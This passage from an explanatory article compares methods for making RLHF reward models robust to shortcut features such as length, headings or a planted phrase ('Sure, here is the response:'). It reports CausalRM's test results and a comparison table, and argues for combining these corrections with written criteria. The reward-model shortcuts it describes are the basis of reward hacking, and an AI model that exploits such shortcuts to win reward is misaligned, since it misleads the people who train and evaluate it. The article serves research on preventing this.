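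CausalRM, introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need a list of shortcuts. It splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts, only one of which can affect the reward. Training discourages the other part from containing anything that predicts the preference, while requiring the two together to preserve the original information. Length and stylistic habits should then end up in the part that can't affect the reward.

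CausalRM was tested by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). In the test data, the phrase was added to responses at random. On test data otherwise similar to the training data, a standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than the same model trained on unaltered data, while CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the same comparison.

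The result is strong for a planted phrase, but the labels alone don't show which predictive features are legitimate. If annotators consistently reward headings, a method that learns only from their choices has no clear basis for treating headings as irrelevant.

| Correction | What developers must supply | Main result | How criteria could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Examples with and without the feature | Less length bias, but no clean fix for sycophancy | Identify features to remove |
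| Ye and colleagues | A list of shortcuts and a measure of each | Near-zero correlation with three shortcuts, but 46.9% on hard pairs | Set the list for each type of prompt |
| *DynaCF* | Rules for edits that keep the meaning | Gains of 8.7 and 4.6 points on hard pairs | Say which edits are harmless |
| CausalRM | No list of shortcuts | A loss of 1.7 points from a planted phrase, against 11.4 | Improve the labels it learns from |

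None of these papers tested its correction together with written criteria. Combining them makes sense because whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the request. If someone asks for a table of opening hours, removing the table makes the answer worse, so *DynaCF* should not reduce a pair's weight because the score falls. If a criterion required a table, the developer would know not to include that edit. For the walking tour, a criterion about accessible routes would still allow the developer to vary the headings.
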